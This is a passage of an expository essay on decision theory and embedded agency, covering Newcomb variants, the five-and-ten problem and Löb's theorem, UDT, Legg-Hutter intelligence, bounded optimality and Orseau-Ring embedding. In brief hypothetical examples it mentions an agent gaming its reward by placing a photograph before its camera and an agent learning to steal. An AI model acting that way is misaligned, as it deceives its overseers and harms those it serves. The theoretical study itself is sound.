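Greene's choice of starting point separates him from Demski. If a predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, the agent's adopting a theory can't have influenced it. Greene says that comparing the results would then be a study of an "agent generator" rather than of the agent's own rationality. If a predictor reads a robot's plans in January and the robot starts running in March, the designer who drew up the plans can affect the forecast, but the robot can't. Demski's function P takes in the robot's procedure and returns a result without accounting for when the procedure took effect, so it scores the robot as if it were the designer. Although Greene defends judging theories by success, he would agree with the causal theorists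 that the best robot to build and the most rational choice for the robot can differ.

### Predictors who prefer two-boxers

Schwarz has another objection, which doesn't depend on timing. He argues that the difference between one-boxers and two-boxers need not show up only in Newcomb's problem. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the agent again faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque one, but the demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in the *original* problem. She puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent would take both boxes in the original, and nothing if it would take one. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so agents who would take one in the original get $1,000, and agents who would take both get $1,001,000.

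Demski's rule against reading source code doesn't exclude this demon, because she only needs to call the procedure at the decision-point from Newcomb's problem and check its output. Greene's condition doesn't exclude her either, because she responds to what the agent would do, not to its theory. So a designer has to know how common such demons are. Suppose an agent faces either the original problem or the Revenge, and both predictors are perfect. Taking one box in the original is then the better policy only if the chance of the Revenge is below about 49.98 percent.

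A commenter on Nesov's post about counterfactual mugging invented a similar companion problem, in which No-mega gives $10,000 to anyone who would *not* have paid Omega and nothing to anyone who would. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a payer averages (1 − p) × $4,950 and a refuser averages p × $10,000, so paying is the better policy if p is below about 33 percent. Another commenter objected that No-mega, MetaOmega and any number of others might equally exist, and that the example felt like cheating. But the designer's answer depends on how likely the agent is to meet each of them, which neither problem specifies.

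A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that people face something like Newcomb's problem all the time, whenever someone judges their character before trusting them, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz wondered how much of this depends on assuming that people care only about money or years in prison. Many also care about other people, integrity and reputation.

Schwarz relies on the same thought when he proposes an alternative for the designer in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose an agent and her clone must each confess or stay silent. If both confess, they get five years each, and if both stay silent, they get one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. If they are selfish and follow CDT, both confess. But if each cares about the other's sentence as much as her own, staying silent is never worse than confessing, and it is much better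 if the other stays silent too. Similarly, a causal agent with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer, which makes it a poor target. Schwarz says that if he wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal agent that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation hardly ever arises.

Demski's test can't compare this design with a selfish updateless agent, because calibration requires the agent's utilities to match the ones that the problem returns. An actual designer can give the agent utilities that don't match. An observer who sees two clones stay silent can't tell whether they did so because they are updateless or because they are kind.

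### One agent, many choices

Demski's reply to MacAskill and Herrmann begins with agents in nature. A shark's skin helps it glide, a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats, and a heart pumps blood for the rest of the body. He argues that we call something an agent because so many of its parts and choices serve common purposes and, with some exceptions, don't conflict. If an agent is a collection of choices with a shared purpose, then good advice about one of those choices shouldn't set it against the others. A theory on which the right policy consists of wrong acts would have the agent working against itself.

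To make this exact, Demski first considers a standard from economics, Pareto optimality. A procedure passes if no other procedure would be better for some of the decision-points that the problem calls and worse for none of them, each judged by its own preferences. The clones who both confess fail this test, because both would prefer a procedure that kept them silent. In counterfactual mugging, however, the only decision-point that P calls is one at which the agent already knows that the coin landed tails. By that decision-point's preferences, refusing saves $100 and no other procedure does better, so the causal agent passes. The first formal version of his principle therefore doesn't require the agent to pay.

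Demski's second version, which he describes as unfinished, makes the answer depend on what the agent is unsure about, which may include what it should care about as well as facts. If the agent cares only about what happens in the real world, then how the coin landed is partly a fact about which outcomes matter to it, and once it knows the result it may refuse to pay without being in conflict with itself. If it is instead sure of a single set of probabilities and utilities that covers both ways the coin could have landed, its purpose is the same before and after the toss, and it should pay. Demski allows for any number of agents between these two.

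So Demski's answer succeeds against the view that acts and policies are *always* separate questions. If an agent still cares about the heads branch after seeing tails, keeping the $100 defeats the purpose the act was supposed to serve, and it is odd to call that the right act. But a causal theorist can claim a different purpose that concerns only the world that turned out to be real, and Demski's own framework permits this. His examples from nature don't show which purpose is right. A shark's skin and heart exist at the same time and keep the same animal alive, whereas only one side of Omega's coin comes up, and the agent who pays helps a version of itself that was never going to exist.

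## Why the agent cannot repeat its designer's calculation

The designer's comparison depends on what Demski and Garrabrant describe as a hole in the world where an agent can go, and the agent doesn't start with such a hole. Any procedure the designer installs is already part of a complete world, in which it performs one act. To predict the result of a different act, the agent has to work out for itself what to change and what to hold fixed. It can get this wrong even when choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

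### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a $10 bill or a $5 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own program, A, and the program of its small world, U, which returns 10 if A returns 10 and 5 if A returns 5. The designer can find the better choice by running U twice, replacing A first with a program that always returns 10 and then with one that always returns 5. U returns 10 in the first run and 5 in the second. These results don't conflict, because they concern different programs. But the agent is asking about A itself, which returns only one number.

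If the agent compares the money it expects given each act, as an EDT agent does, it cannot evaluate an act that it is certain it won't take. Suppose it has already worked out that it will take the $10. The probability that it gets $5, given that it takes the $5 bill, is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that it takes that bill, which is 0/0. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the same thing happens in any deterministic world that the agent can describe accurately enough, since the description gives zero probability to every act but one. A standard Bayesian agent can't avoid the problem by being uncertain about what its own known program returns, because that is a logical truth and the agent assigns probability 1 to all logical truths.

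Demski and Garrabrant then try an agent that uses logic instead of probabilities. Their version of A spends some time looking for proofs of sentences of this form, where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10:

*If A returns 5, then U returns x; and if A returns 10, then U returns y.*

If A finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. If A searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though one wouldn't expect a proof that the $5 bill is worth more.

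The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a formal system that can reason about its own proofs, and any statement P. Löb's theorem says that if the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P. With □ for "the system proves", this is

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if P has a proof in the system, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. It therefore cannot prove this for every P, although one might expect a trustworthy system to do so.

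Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, then U returns 5; and if A returns 10, then U returns 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. Given enough time, A finds it.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A does not return 10. In logic, an "if" sentence whose first part is false counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P.
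6. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*, although every step is valid and the conclusion is true. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that it would get nothing by taking the $10, and the proof holds only because the agent takes the $5. Thinking longer doesn't help, since a version of the agent that gave up early would have taken the $10 by default.

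They admit to cheating slightly, because their program treats the two bills differently. A fairer program would look for any proof of what both acts lead to, then take the better act. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, since the genuine proof is very short. But if U is replaced with a program that does the same thing in a roundabout way, a genuine proof has to work through all the added steps, while a spurious one can skip them, so the shortest proof will be spurious.

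Soares and Fallenstein describe a form of UDT that does get the $10. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for a proof that one of its options leads to each, and acts on the first proof it finds. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with $10 and easily proves that taking the $10 bill leads there. It could be misled only by a proof that taking the *$5* bill leads to $10, which would require first proving that it won't take the $5 bill. But if it found that misleading proof, it would take the $5 bill, so the system would have proved something false. A consistent system therefore contains no such proof. Other agents get the same protection from a "chicken rule", which makes them immediately do anything they prove they won't do.

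These tricks work by keeping the agent from proving what it is about to do, so they only protect an agent that is reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always answers "Low" when "High" would pay 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. If the same search is used to find the best option for that program, it may return "Med", because the program provably never answers "Med" and anything follows from a falsehood. They wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. A designer can replace the rock with something else, but someone who has only a description of the world with the rock in it must first decide what it would mean for the rock to have answered differently.

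People don't usually have this trouble. Someone who is certain they will take the $10 and wonders what would happen otherwise may come up with a silly explanation, like "I'd have to be blind", but will still see that the $5 is worse. Demski and Garrabrant worry that attempts to write this reasoning down as a formal procedure keep running into the problem. They aren't predicting that intelligent machines will pass up the $10.

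### Uncertainty and random trials

Demski and Garrabrant think the problem often remains even if an agent is uncertain of what it will do. A real agent may know its program perfectly and still be uncertain, because its hardware could fail. But if it is 95 percent sure that it is in a five-and-ten problem, it can construct the spurious proof for that 95 percent.

A little uncertainty removes the division by zero, but the resulting answer may be absurd. Suppose an agent takes the $5 unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, and that such damage costs it $100. Given that it takes the $10, it has almost certainly been hit, so it expects to end up $90 worse off. Given that it takes the $5, it expects to be $5 better off. It therefore takes the $5 every time, even though its estimates are all accurate. Soares and Fallenstein add that if such an agent found itself taking the $10, it would pay a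 good deal to have itself reset. The $10 looks worse only because the agent counts the damage that would lead it to take the $10, which is not a consequence of taking it.

A designer can force the agent to try each act occasionally rather than rely on accidents. This is called *epsilon-exploration*, where epsilon is the small probability of a forced trial. Over many similar games, the agent will sometimes take the $10, find that nothing terrible happens, and correct its estimate. The agent must not be able to predict the trials, or it may treat forced choices as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. A designer can arrange this with a rule that makes the agent switch to another act whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

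Exploration is the closest an agent gets to its designer's method of trying things out, but it changes only the agent's action, not the agent itself. Demski and Garrabrant show why that matters with an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. If the applicant steals only in a rare random trial, the interviewer may fail to predict it, or may think it isn't worth punishing. So the agent does better in the trials when it steals. If it concludes that stealing is better in general, it will start to steal routinely, and interviewers will turn it away. A designer would have compared a guard who steals with a guard who doesn't, and an honest guard can't make that comparison by stealing at random, however many times it tries.

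One could also forbid the agent to predict its own act while it is deliberating. Some philosophers think prediction and decision belong to separate standpoints, so that combining them is a mistake or even bad faith. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) traces this idea to Kant, who wanted to make room for human freedom alongside science, and argues against it. Whatever the ban's merits for people, it would do little for an embedded agent, because others could still predict the agent's actions. Suppose a predictor tells the agent what it will do. If the agent always does the opposite, the predictor must either be wrong or keep quiet. If the agent would go along with any of several announcements, the predictor can steer it by choosing among them. The agent can protect itself by settling in advance how it will respond to each thing it might hear, which requires it to think of itself as something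 others can predict.

### Agent simulates predictor

Knowing too much about the predictor causes trouble in "agent simulates predictor", a variant of Newcomb's problem, just as self-knowledge did in the five-and-ten problem. Gary Drescher described the problem informally, and Vladimir Slepnev formalised a version of it in 2011. The predictor reasons well but has a slow computer, while the agent has a fast one and can run the predictor's whole program.

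The agent discovers the prediction and so learns whether the opaque box is full. Either way, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so it takes both. The predictor can't run the agent's program, but it can reason that the agent will discover the prediction, whatever it is, and take both boxes. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

A designer would have installed a one-line program, "take the opaque box". The slow predictor could immediately see what this program does, so the program would get the million. The agent gets $999,000 less because of its extra computing power.

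*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* works through two formal versions. Both use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, which are strong enough to prove that whatever PA proves is true. The agent goes through the payoffs from highest to lowest, looking for a proof that one of its acts leads to each.

In the first version, the predictor searches all PA proofs, while the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a certain length. The agent can prove that the predictor will predict one-boxing if and only if the agent takes one box. It fails to prove that any choice leads to $1,001,000, then proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, and takes one box. The predictor finds a proof that the agent takes one box and fills the box.

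In the second version, the agent and predictor swap systems, so the agent now has the unlimited search and the predictor has the stronger axioms. The predictor's search is now finite, so PA can prove how it ends and therefore what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,001,000, the top outcome on its list. If the box is empty, the best it can prove is that taking both leads to $1,000. The agent takes both either way, and the predictor has a short proof that it will.

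A commenter on the post noted that the second agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so perhaps it has no reason to trust the predictor and is right to take both boxes. The commenter was still worried, because the agent proves that taking one box would get it $0 and finds no proof that it would get $1,000,000. I think the worry is the stronger point. As with the two bills, the proof is correct only because of what the agent does next.

 

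This problem is harder than the usual Newcomb's problem because the predictor reasons about the agent's program, which Demski's test doesn't allow. Two programs that both take one box can fare differently if the predictor can prove this about only one of them. The agent therefore has to reach the right answer in a way that a slower reasoner can follow.

Slepnev also invented a game without boxes in which the better predictor loses. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A person plays against a UDT agent that can simulate people perfectly. The person doesn't know how UDT works but has heard that it predicts very well, and so writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1, which it does. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that greater predictive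 power can harm an agent. A designer who could publish the agent's program in advance might prefer one that writes 9 whatever the other player does.

### Bringing the designer's view inside

If designers choose better than agents do, an agent that can rewrite itself might act as its own designer before it faces a problem. Soares and Fallenstein describe a causal agent that is about to be copied and will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy, in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, turning itself into a cooperator would cause both players to cooperate, so it makes the change. If it hasn't changed by the time it is copied, it has no reason to do so afterwards, because changing one copy no longer affects the other.

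A causal agent will redesign itself only for problems that haven't begun. In a case called Retro Blackmail, a researcher has a copy of the agent's original program and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent has a chance to alter itself. An agent that would make itself refuse to pay does well, because the researcher can predict this change from the original program and won't release the virus. But the researcher already has the copy, so the causal agent reasons that altering itself now won't affect what the copy does, and that if the blackmail comes anyway, paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If it is sure that the copy would also decline the change, it would pay up to $49 million to stop anyone from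 making it refuse.

UDT is meant to let the agent do the designer's calculation for problems that have already begun as well. Wei Dai's first statement of it, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), treats the physical world as a program that runs the agent's program as a subroutine. When the agent receives an input, it finds every place where the world-program calls it with that input and chooses the output that gives the best result for the whole run. This is very close to the designer's decision problem, except that the agent solves it. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher's stolen copy is one of the places where the world-program calls the agent's program, so the agent treats its own refusal and the copy's as one decision, and no virus arrives.

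The high/low card game, in which Alice loses p² dollars if Bob puts the chance of a high card at p, shows how far this departs from choosing on the spot. Bob loses p² if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If he thinks the chance of a high card is h, his expected loss is h(1 − p)² + (1 − h)p², which is smallest when p = h, so he has every reason to be honest. Suppose that Alice always hides a high card and shows a low one with probability s. Bob's probability for a hidden card is then 1/(2 − s), and Alice's expected loss before the deal is

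1 / (2(2 − s)) dollars

This average loss increases with s, from 25 cents if Alice never shows a low card to 50 cents if she always does, so a designer of Alices would set s to zero. But if an Alice has a low card and Bob expects her to hide it, she can save 25 cents by showing it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that before the deal she would have wanted to visibly commit to keeping it hidden. Under UDT she acts as if she had. They also note that the game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

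### What the agent has to know beforehand

Alice can do this calculation because she knows what was in the deck. If she got a bonus of 10 cents for showing a low card, always hiding would beat always showing a low card only if more than 10 percent of the deck were high. She can't determine this from her own card. Once she has seen that it is low, she is certain of that whatever the deck was like, but the right policy still depends on the probability of drawing a high card, which is now irrelevant to her present situation.

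A CDT or EDT agent can choose using only its present state of mind. A UDT agent also needs its prior, which a decision problem in the designer's sense doesn't include. So although each calibrated problem has an optimal updateless procedure, no single procedure is optimal for all of them unless the right prior comes with the problem. This is a minor limitation for someone who already thinks of agents as starting out with a prior, as AIXI does, but a more serious one for anyone who wanted a rule that works without a prior.

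Demski and Garrabrant have a further objection. UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation it might end up in, and an agent that is smaller than its world can't list them all. It has to be able to think of new possibilities, and when it does, its earlier self has left no instructions. (The assumption that the truth is somewhere on the agent's list is realizability, which causes trouble well beyond UDT.)

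The problem is worse when the agent learns mathematical facts. In "agent simulates predictor", the agent uses its fast computer to learn what a certain program returns. If it had chosen its policy before running that program, it could have taken one box and become rich. Perhaps, then, an updateless agent should ignore some of its own calculations as well as its observations. But it can't ignore all of them, since it needs calculation to find out what any policy leads to. Demski and Garrabrant list this as an open problem called *logical updatelessness*. The designer in the example avoids it by knowing which problem the agent will face, and therefore which calculations the agent should ignore.

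### Whether an outside verdict is enough

Chris Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, suggests that an agent can get alternatives to compare by forgetting some of what it knows. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 that knows it maximises money also knows that it will take the $10, so it has nothing left to decide. Leong's agent therefore forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. It then expects 10 − 5p dollars, which is highest when p is zero. It doesn't need to reason about impossible acts or run random trials. In transparent Newcomb, the agent should forget that it has seen a full box. Two consistent cases then remain. In the first, the agent sees a full box and takes only that box, and in the second, it sees an empty box and takes both. The agent gets more money in the first case.

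It is hard to know which facts the agent should forget. Leong gives an example in which one-boxers later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while two-boxers choose between nothing and $10 million. An agent that has forgotten how it makes decisions can't tell which sum it would pick, so it can't work out the value of one-boxing or two-boxing. Leong's remedy is to compare policies that cover all the choices. A commenter asked why there should be any good way to select the facts to erase, other than having a person work through each puzzle by hand. A person can do that by looking at the problem from outside, which the agent can't do. Leong answered that a method that worked only by hand would still be welcome if it explained people's intuitions about these cases.

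Demski raised a related point with Leong in the comments on the post, but they were asking different questions. Leong wanted a clear criterion for an external evaluator to judge whether an agent had decided well, and would have counted that as substantial progress. Demski replied that the agent's need to judge for itself is "quite central" to what is confusing about decisions.

Leong starts with a complete description of a universe in which someone has marked one part as the agent. The agent does one thing, and the question is which other actions were open to it. The usual puzzles don't raise this question because they list the options and payoffs. Leong distinguishes the complete description, the puzzle as an outside observer sees it, and the puzzle as the agent sees it. On this account, Demski was working on how to get from the second to the third, while relying on an unexamined assumption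 about how to get from the first to the second. Leong also thought it fair to criticise an agent for missing an option it never considered, which an outsider can do and the agent can't. The five-and-ten problem gives Leong's view some support, because the agent that takes the $5 has judged for itself and has a valid proof that it chose correctly.

Demski started from a different version of that problem. The theorist has a world with two bills on a table and a gap where the agent goes, and must find a program that takes the $10 through reasoning that would also work elsewhere. That program will know its own source code and face a world with no gap. The theorist can see from the start that the program should take the $10, but this doesn't help the program reach the same conclusion. Demski also didn't find the list of options very mysterious, because someone programming a robot knows which movements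 it can make. The hard part is working out what would follow from the movements the robot knows it won't make. Demski thought forgetting had so many free parameters that a rule for what to forget would be about as hard to find as the theory it was meant to support. Leong said that the same is true of "deontology" or "virtue ethics", and that forgetting at least leads to consistent situations.

By the end they mostly agreed that they differed over what to investigate first. But Demski also objected that the theorist is embedded too. Nobody inside the world has the complete description that Leong starts from, so a good theory should also work without one. This objection counts more against the complete description than against the external evaluator. An engineer testing two robots in a warehouse is part of the same world as they are and has no perfect model of it, but can still swap one robot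 for the other. The engineer can't do this for every situation the robots will meet, and when a robot meets one that nobody tested, it has to work out the consequences of its options without a second robot to compare itself with.

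## Scoring programs that run inside the world they act on

An engineer comparing two robots in a warehouse needs a way to score them. The best-known formal scores treat a robot's program as if it ran outside the warehouse and sent in its decisions. Later definitions move the program's memory, and finally its computation, into the world, but the question is still which program the engineer should install.

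### Legg's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turn this into a formula. The agent π and the environment μ take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. The agent's score is

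Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum is over every environment that has computable probabilities and a total reward that never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so simple environments get the most weight. AIXI, which weights environments in the same way, gets the highest possible score.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing elsewhere. An agent that only keeps a table of which actions have brought the most reward after each observation scores higher. But it can't learn to alternate between two actions when alternating is rewarded, and it tends to sit at the bottom of a playground slide because climbing brings no reward until the next turn. Agents that remember two turns, or plan two turns ahead, solve these problems and generally score higher still.

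The agent's thinking takes place outside μ. Legg and Hutter put no limits on how π works, so it may be an uncomputable function or, like Alexei, a person pressing buttons. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares 2015) describes a game that Legg and Hutter's measure can't express. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can do an enormous calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Whether cracking the box is the better choice depends on how much heat the agent's hardware gives off while it thinks. The environments in Legg and Hutter's measure receive only the agent's actions, so none can respond to this heat.

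Soares also objects that the measure counts the reward an agent observes instead of what happens in the world. If an agent gets its reward from smiling faces on a video feed, it can score very well by putting a photograph of them in front of the camera.

The weights also depend on which universal computer runs the programs, because program length varies with the computer. This computer is part of neither the agent nor its environments. Legg and Hutter consider this a small problem, because switching computers adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program. But *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice "highly nontrivial". Even 20 extra bits would change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

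### The best program for a given machine

Orseau and Ring point out that an agent designed to maximise Legg's measure would compute forever and never act. In 1995, Stuart Russell had already defined a standard that avoids this, called *bounded optimality*, which a program meets if it is the best one that a given machine can run. Tash was criticising an earlier version of this approach.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give the definition. Let M be the machine, L the set of programs it can run, and p(E) the designer's probability for each environment E. When M runs a program l in E, the environment goes through a sequence of states, and U(l, M, E) is the utility of that sequence. The bounded-optimal program is

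l* = argmax Σ p(E) × U(l, M, E)

where the sum is over environments and "argmax" picks the program in L that makes the sum largest.

A chess program that searches every line of play to the end will choose the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and keep searching after it has lost on time. No program on a personal computer can play perfectly under tournament rules. But of the programs that fit into eight megabytes of memory, at least one must have the best expected result. Bounded optimality requires only that result, so it can always be achieved.

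Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A machine has to sort letters, and each letter must go into its bin before the next one arrives. A quick rule is right about 70 percent of letters and always on time. An exact method is always right but finishes in time for only 60 percent of them. If a letter sorted correctly and on time counts as 1 and any other letter as 0, the average scores are

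quick rule: 0.70 × 1.00 = 0.70

exact method: 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60

The quick rule is the better program, even though the exact method never gives a wrong answer. On a faster machine, the exact method might finish on time for 90 percent of letters and score higher. On the original machine, a third program could run the quick rule first and replace its answer whenever the exact method finishes on time. If the quick rule takes almost no time and does equally well on easy and hard letters, this program correctly sorts 60 percent of letters by the exact method and 70 percent of the rest by the quick rule, for a score of 0.88. A designer who compares every program the machine can run will find this one too.

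Russell and Subramanian prove results for machines that run rules from a fixed list. If the deadline is known, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If the deadline is uncertain, it may be worth running several rules in a row and using the best answer found by then. In their example, three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. Running all three in order has an expected value of 0.25, and so does running the middle rule alone. Running only the highest-quality rule has an expected value of 0.21, because 70 percent of the time it doesn't finish.

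Choosing among programs can also change how agents behave toward each other. If two players with unlimited computing power play a known number of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone) is for both to defect. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if both players are sufficiently simple machines, and they credit this to the shift from selecting actions to selecting programs.

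In their account, designers control programs, and the utility function U, which is "external to the agent and its environment", defines the designer's problem. The highest-scoring program need not contain any representation of the utility function. Since U applies to the states of the environment, an agent gains nothing by putting a photograph in front of its camera unless the designer wanted photographs. But the environment still receives only actions, so M never gives off heat, and nothing in the environment can damage M or alter the program.

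### Code that the environment can rewrite

Orseau and Ring first combine Legg's measure with Russell's. They give the agent a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of computing steps per turn, and let it choose both an action and the program it will run next. This agent can improve itself, but nobody else can change its code.

In *space embedding*, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment. On turn t, the agent's program πₜ writes a draft π′ of its successor. The environment then determines the program πₜ₊₁ that will actually run next, which may be the draft, an improved version or a ruined one. If h is the history up to and including πₜ, and h′ is the same history with the rest of the turn added, the value of πₜ is

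V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(π′) Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h, π′) × [γₜ u(h′) + V(πₜ₊₁, h′)]

The first sum is over drafts and the second over successors. πₜ(π′) is the probability that the agent writes the draft π′, and ρ gives the probability that the environment responds with πₜ₊₁. The utility u measures how good the history is, from 0 to 1, and γₜ is the weight of turn t. The equation doesn't need separate symbols for actions and observations, because the environment can read from the agent's memory and write to it directly.

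Unlike AIXI, an agent in this position could in principle predict that its programmers will give it new sensors or more efficient code. But its thinking still happens outside the world, on an unlimited computer that works out what πₜ does and returns the result immediately, so even an uncomputable program is a candidate.

### No agent is best everywhere

An environment that can read an agent's code can base its rewards on that code. Orseau and Ring observe that, for every agent π, some environment always gives π a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. The environment only has to check whether the agent is π. So no agent does at least as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

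Sensible behavior can also hurt an agent in an environment that doesn't read its code. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player gets the note for answering yes and loses it for answering no. An intelligent player will soon say yes every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who misses the pattern might say no and survive. This game punishes an answer, so any player could survive by saying no in that round. In Orseau and Ring's example, π gets no reward whatever it does, while a different program that makes exactly the same choices gets full reward.

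Greene and Demski both exclude environments like this from their tests of decision theories. Orseau and Ring can't, because they want to model a world where other things can read or destroy an agent's code, so they average over environments instead. An environment that is hostile to π lowers π's score only in proportion to that environment's probability, so a designer can still look for the program with the best average, though which program that is depends on ρ.

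Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes a related result from a companion paper by Orseau and Ring, about an environment that can alter an agent's memory. Every deterministic agent earns no reward there, while an agent that chooses at random among n actions earns an average reward of 1/n. Hibbard compares this to matching pennies, in which no opponent can outguess a player who chooses at random.

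### An environment that computes the agent

*Space-time embedding* removes the outside computer. The environment carries out the agent's computation along with everything else, so it also determines how much computing the agent can do. The draft and the environment's response merge into one step, which leaves only a sequence of states π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on. Orseau and Ring's final definition is

π* = argmax V(π₁), where π₁ has at most l bits

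V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

- π₁ is the agent's initial program, and l is the largest number of bits that its programmers are ready to use for it. The limit applies only at the start, so the agent may grow later.
- πₜ is what the environment has turned the agent into by step t. The sum is over all the possibilities.
- ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) is the probability of πₜ given the earlier states. It covers both the agent's own thinking and everything that the rest of the world does to it.
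- u(π₁…πₜ) is the utility at step t, between 0 and 1.
- γₜ is the weight of step t. The weights add up to 1, which keeps the total finite.
- V(π₁…πₜ) is the value of everything after step t, calculated in the same way.

V(π₁) is therefore the weighted total utility the designer can expect from installing π₁, and π* is the initial program with the highest V.

For example, the environment could be a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules based on their neighbours' states. The initial program is a pattern in a small square of cells, and the cells around it may start in any state. One part of the pattern is the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 as long as the heart keeps its shape and 0 otherwise. Gliders, patterns that travel across the grid, may come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial pattern is the one whose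 heart survives longest on average.

If the square is large enough, the best pattern might detect gliders and react to them in sophisticated ways. But suppose gliders have a 10 percent chance of destroying a bare heart at each step, and only a 1 percent chance if the heart has a wall around it. The wall raises the heart's average lifetime from 10 steps to 100, so it is worth having if it fits into l bits. It counts as part of the program even though it calculates nothing about gliders. As with Wyeth's boat, the best thing to build may not be intelligent. Even an intelligent pattern wouldn't need to represent the goal of protecting its heart, because that goal belongs to the designer's utility function.

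In this framework, only the initial state has a definite boundary between agent and environment. The heart may drift away from the cells where it started. After the initial state, πₜ is just the part of the environment that the utility function takes into account, which could be the entire grid. Orseau and Ring consider it a strength that the framework lets us ask where an agent ends, or what it means for an agent to die. In the traditional picture, the agent is immortal and its boundary is fixed from the start.

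### Who makes the choice

AIXI's formula has a maximisation for each action the agent will choose. The space-time formula has only one, over the initial program π₁, followed by sums over what the environment does. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise "genuine choice". The agent's later choices result from computations that the environment performs. They add that the programmers are also part of the environment, so the agent ultimately results from the environment's initial conditions.

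This second point undermines the first. If an agent's choices aren't genuine because the environment computes them, the programmers' choices aren't genuine either. It makes more sense to say that whether a choice is genuine depends on the frame, in Garrabrant's sense of "frame". In a frame whose rows are initial programs, the programmers choose and the agent's behaviour is a result. Someone deciding which programmers to hire could draw a different frame, in which the program those programmers write is also a result.

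Programmers who are part of the world also have Emmy's problem. To use the formula, they need to know what would follow from every possible π₁, including programs they won't install. If ρ describes the whole world, including the programmers, and they are certain to install one program, then every other program has probability zero. The expected result of installing one of those is 0/0, as it was for the agent with the two bills. Orseau and Ring avoid this by treating π₁ as a free input, so their ρ leaves out the programmers' decision.

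This does little harm in ordinary engineering, but it matters if somebody has predicted what the programmers will do. Suppose a predictor studied them last year and filled a box with money if she expected them to build a one-boxer. Their choice of program is evidence about the box but can't affect it. The formula doesn't specify whether ρ should take that evidence into account, so the programmers have to solve a Newcomb problem of their own before they can calculate V.

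Demski and Garrabrant object that this definition of intelligence still relies on a "super-intelligent designer" who stands outside the world and picks an agent to put into it. An embedded agent can't leave the universe to work out how it ought to think. Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of rational belief for an agent in that position, with foundations as strong as those dualistic agents already have.

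Orseau and Ring recognize that an embedded agent affects its environment just by calculating, so an agent that works out the consequences of its actions is partly calculating about itself. They avoid this problem by computing the value of each candidate program and selecting the best, which may or may not reason about itself. In the five-and-ten problem, this method would select a program that takes the $10. That would be enough for a designer who only wanted to install the program, but it wouldn't explain how an agent can reason that it should take the $10, which is what Demski and Garrabrant want to know.

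### An agent that chooses its successor

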